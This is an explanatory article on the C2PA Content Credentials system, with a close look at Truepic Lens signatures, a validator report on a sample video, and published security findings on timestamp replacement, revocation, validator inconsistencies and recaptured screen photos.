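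The policy also excludes any certificate that a software vendor uses to sign for several organisations, because listing it would mark all the vendor's customers as verified publishers. Certificates already on the list stay there after they expire, even if IPTC later changes its requirements. The BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada certificates from the 2024 trial should therefore still be available to anyone checking pictures signed with them.

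## What does a valid signature prove, and where can it fail?

A valid signature shows that the protected parts of a file and its assertions haven't been altered, and an accepted certificate identifies the product that signed them. Neither proves that the assertions are true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) also distinguishes an unaltered record from a truthful one. Google tells Google Photos users that Content Credentials can't show whether a photo is real or fake.

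On its blog, Truepic calls a clip it signed the "first authentic video on YouTube" with Content Credentials. That wording is less careful than YouTube's label on the clip, which attributes the capture to Truepic's technology. That attribution is about as much as the signature can support.

### A validator's report on a Truepic video

C2PA's public test files include a seven-second video that Truepic signed on 12 February 2023. In October 2025, a Japanese freelance engineer used it in a tutorial, *【C2PA】ffmpegで変換して署名する* (太田, 2025), which includes the full report from c2patool.

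According to the manifest, a Google Pixel 5 recorded the video in or near Rochester, New York. The certificate names "Truepic Lens SDK v1.1.3 in Vision Camera v3.1.5", so the signing app was apparently Truepic's own Vision camera. The tool gave these results:

| Check | Result | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Match | The protected bytes have not changed since signing | Whether the scene was real |
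| Assertion hashes | All seven match | The time, location, device and other details are as signed | Whether the phone recorded them correctly |
| Signature | Valid | Whoever held the private key signed this claim | Who that was |
| Certificate | Expired, with no result for the chain | The certificate names Truepic's app | Whether an accepted CA vouches for that name |
| Timestamp | Hash matches, but the authority is untrusted | The Truepic Lens Time-Stamping Authority's statement belongs to this signature | Whether to believe the time it gives, 18:40:19 UTC |

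The last two rows decide whether the video passes. In version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA (2026) tells validators to ignore a timestamp from an authority they don't accept and compare the certificate with today's date instead. The certificate has expired, so the video fails. A validator that accepts Truepic's time-stamping authority would compare the certificate with the February 2023 timestamp. If it also accepts Truepic's root certificate, the same file should pass.

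The tool may have reported "untrusted" because it had no list of accepted authorities loaded, rather than because of a problem with Truepic. It gave the same result for a DigiCert timestamp elsewhere in the report. The report also lists the signature as inside the certificate's validity period but the certificate as expired, probably because the tool used the timestamp for the first check and the current date for the second.

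The report ends with the overall verdict "Valid", which is easy to misread. It applies to a half-size copy that the engineer had made and signed with a test certificate, listing Truepic's original as an ingredient. C2PA ranks "Valid" below "Trusted", which also requires a certificate chain to an accepted authority.

Truepic's manifest contains some details an investigator can cross-check. One assertion records the phone's orientation and movement and an air pressure of about 995 hectopascals, which the investigator could compare with local weather records. The signed capture time is only one second before the timestamp, although the clip lasts 7.4 seconds, so Lens presumably set the capture time when filming ended.

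None of this establishes what was in front of the camera. The file name includes "zoetrope", the name of a spinning drum that makes still pictures appear to move. If the video shows one, the recording of that illusion is genuine and the signature is still valid.

### What the 2026 security analysis found

Golaszewski and colleagues published the most thorough outside study of C2PA in April 2026. Most of them work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and Krawetz is a co-author. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators, and version 0.1 of the Conformance Program, and they tested Google's Pixel 10. Their published summary doesn't mention Truepic, so whether a finding applies to Truepic's files depends on how Lens signs them.

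The formal part of the study used the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, a program that takes a model of a protocol and works out what could happen if an attacker can intercept and alter messages. The signer and the validator always agreed on the assertions, but could disagree on the timestamp.

The study concludes that C2PA fails to meet any of its security goals, but the researchers didn't break the signatures. In the abstract for a presentation two months earlier, UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Talk* (2026), they wrote that C2PA "achieves its limited goal" of making changes to assertions detectable. The harsher conclusion in April depends heavily on revocation. If validators still accept a key known to be stolen, the thief can use it to sign anything.

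The timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so someone can remove it and attach another. The researchers did this to a picture, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site displayed the altered date without warning that it might not be the original.

Lens uses the same kind of timestamp, so its files have this weakness too, but its short-lived certificates limit the effect. An honest time-stamping authority only writes the current time, so replacing the timestamp can make a photo look newer but not older. C2PA also requires validators to reject a signature if its trusted timestamp is outside the certificate's validity period. A replacement can therefore make a Lens photo signed online look at most a day newer, and the file would still show the signed capture time recorded by the phone.

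Deleting the timestamp does more damage, because a Lens photo signed online would then stop validating once its 24-hour certificate expired. But anyone who can alter the file can also remove the whole manifest, which C2PA doesn't try to prevent.

The study's best example of the revocation problem involves a Nikon camera. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera could sign a picture it should have refused, and Adam Horshack demonstrated this with an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe's validator still marked the signature as valid. Another validator, Verifieddit, marked it as invalid, but neither validator showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

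C2PA makes the online revocation check optional because querying the CA can reveal which file someone is examining. It also bars signing software from using revocation lists, which a validator could download whole, because the lists can be large. The researchers argue that lists would be better for privacy. They seem to be right, since a CA that sends everyone the same list doesn't learn which certificate a person is checking.

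Privacy is an especially weak reason for websites to skip checking a certificate with the certificate authority (CA). McCollum (2026), in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, points out that sites where people upload files for checking already receive the whole file, the user's IP address and the time of the upload. The site could ask the CA itself, without revealing the user's address.

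Among Truepic's files, this matters most for Lens photos signed offline and for files from server customers who don't use short-lived certificates. The c2patool report on the sample video contains no revocation result.

The researchers also found that validators gave contradictory results for the same image, including on whether AI had generated it. They blame missing version information, rules that let validators ignore malformed fields, and a Conformance Program that doesn't examine validators' source code. Truepic had partly dealt with the missing version information. An assertion in its 2023 video states that the manifest follows version 1.2 of the specification, but the assertion is in Truepic's own format, so other companies have no particular reason to make their validators read it. Validators can still give contradictory results for Truepic's files because different validators can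 accept different CAs and time-stamping authorities.

Signing software can leave some bytes out of the file hash, which C2PA allows so that people can remove private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left out the ordinary location metadata, and the researchers also changed the location in one of its photos. ProofMode Verify, a conforming validator, displayed the false location without flagging the change.

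That alteration would not work on the signed location in a Lens photo, but a viewer could display the unprotected metadata instead. The sample video's hash leaves out the manifest, the file-type header and an index, none of which contains the picture or sound.

Signed files can also stop validating while their owners still need them. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's pilot scheme validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed it. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, but a photo that Lens signs offline stays valid for six months at most.

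### What C2PA changed in version 2.3

The researchers say that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions. Their summary doesn't list the adopted suggestions, but two changes in C2PA's version history match their complaints. Software can now declare which version of the specification it used to create or validate a manifest, and it can record which trust list it used to check an ingredient.

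These changes should make it easier to find out why two validators give different results, but they don't remove the differences. They also can't help with Truepic's existing files, because adding a field to a claim requires signing it again.

Version 2.3 still made the online revocation check optional and still banned revocation lists. It also added more flexible exclusions for one kind of file hash, although the researchers had recommended protecting the whole file. They say version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

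### Do short-lived certificates limit the damage from a stolen key?

Truepic argues that a stolen key is of little use if its certificate expires within a day. The study makes this more persuasive, because if validators often ignore revocation, expiry may be the only thing that reliably stops a thief. Adobe's check still accepted Nikon's certificate months after Nikon revoked it. With a 24-hour certificate, nobody could have made new, validly timestamped signatures after the first day.

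A certificate's expiry limits how long a thief could sign forgeries, but not how many. A thief could sign thousands of pictures in a day, and with genuine timestamps those pictures could continue to pass validation for years. To withdraw them, Truepic would have to discover the theft and revoke the expired certificate, and validators would have to check for the revocation.

A short certificate lifetime offers even less protection if the attacker controls the phone rather than a copy of the key. Lens renews its certificates automatically, so a compromised phone that still passed Truepic's checks could presumably keep getting new ones.

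On the Pixel 10, Google has gone further than Truepic. The phone uses each key and certificate for only one photo, and its protected clock can issue trusted timestamps offline as long as the phone stays switched on (Lynch and Hanna, 2025, *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*). This design avoids the long-lived offline certificate that Lens needs, but it relies on hardware that an app can't add to a phone.

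### Why a signing camera depends on the phone

A security chip can't verify that the picture it is signing came from the camera, so the certificate authority (CA) has to rely on attestation. On the Pixel 10, the CA can use attestation to check whether the phone started securely, how recently it received security updates, which app requested the key, and whether the key is in the chip.

Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that all of this depends on the app and operating system being intact and up to date. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) showed in August that compromised Android phones can produce valid camera credentials for images no camera took.

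Lens also depends on attestation. On Android it probably relies on similar protections, although Truepic's documentation doesn't name the service, so it likely has the same weakness. This is an inference from Lens's design, not a test result. The finding doesn't apply directly to iPhones, where Lens uses Apple's service.

According to Buchanan, Google apparently removed the "captured with a camera" label from one of his example videos on YouTube. That is Google's only known response, and it does not fix the problem on the phones. It is unclear whether Truepic or C2PA has replied.

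### Photographs of screens

A dishonest insurance customer may be able to deceive an insurer without tampering with a phone. Suppose the tenant had no flood, found a picture of a flooded kitchen online, and photographed it on her monitor using Lens. The signature would be valid, and the time, location and phone model would be correct. The pixels would also have come straight from the camera's sensor.

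Truepic looks for this with a separate recapture check on its server after the customer uploads the photo. The software gives each photo a score from 0 to 1 and flags it as a recapture if the score is above 0.5. It can also warn that the photo contains a screen. A person then has to review the photo, since a real kitchen might have a television in it. If the photo is too blurred to analyse, the software marks it for manual review. The Rochester sample photo scored 0 and passed.

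The phone signs the photo before the server analyses it, so the manifest doesn't include the recapture result. If the insurer forwards the file to a court or another company, the recipient can verify the signature but must get the recapture result from the insurer or run a new check. A customer that uses Lens without uploading photos to Truepic doesn't get the recapture check.

Truepic's documentation gives no figures for how often the check misses a photographed screen or flags a genuine photo. Without them, readers can't treat a score of 0.5 as a 50% chance of fraud. The documentation describes a recapture as a picture of a screen, so it is unclear how well the software detects a photographed print.

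Truepic's reverse image search may catch a picture copied from the web, but Truepic warns that it can miss a match if the photo is heavily cropped or the lighting is very different. An insurer could test both checks on its own collection of genuine photos and photos of screens and prints, all taken with the kinds of phones its customers use.
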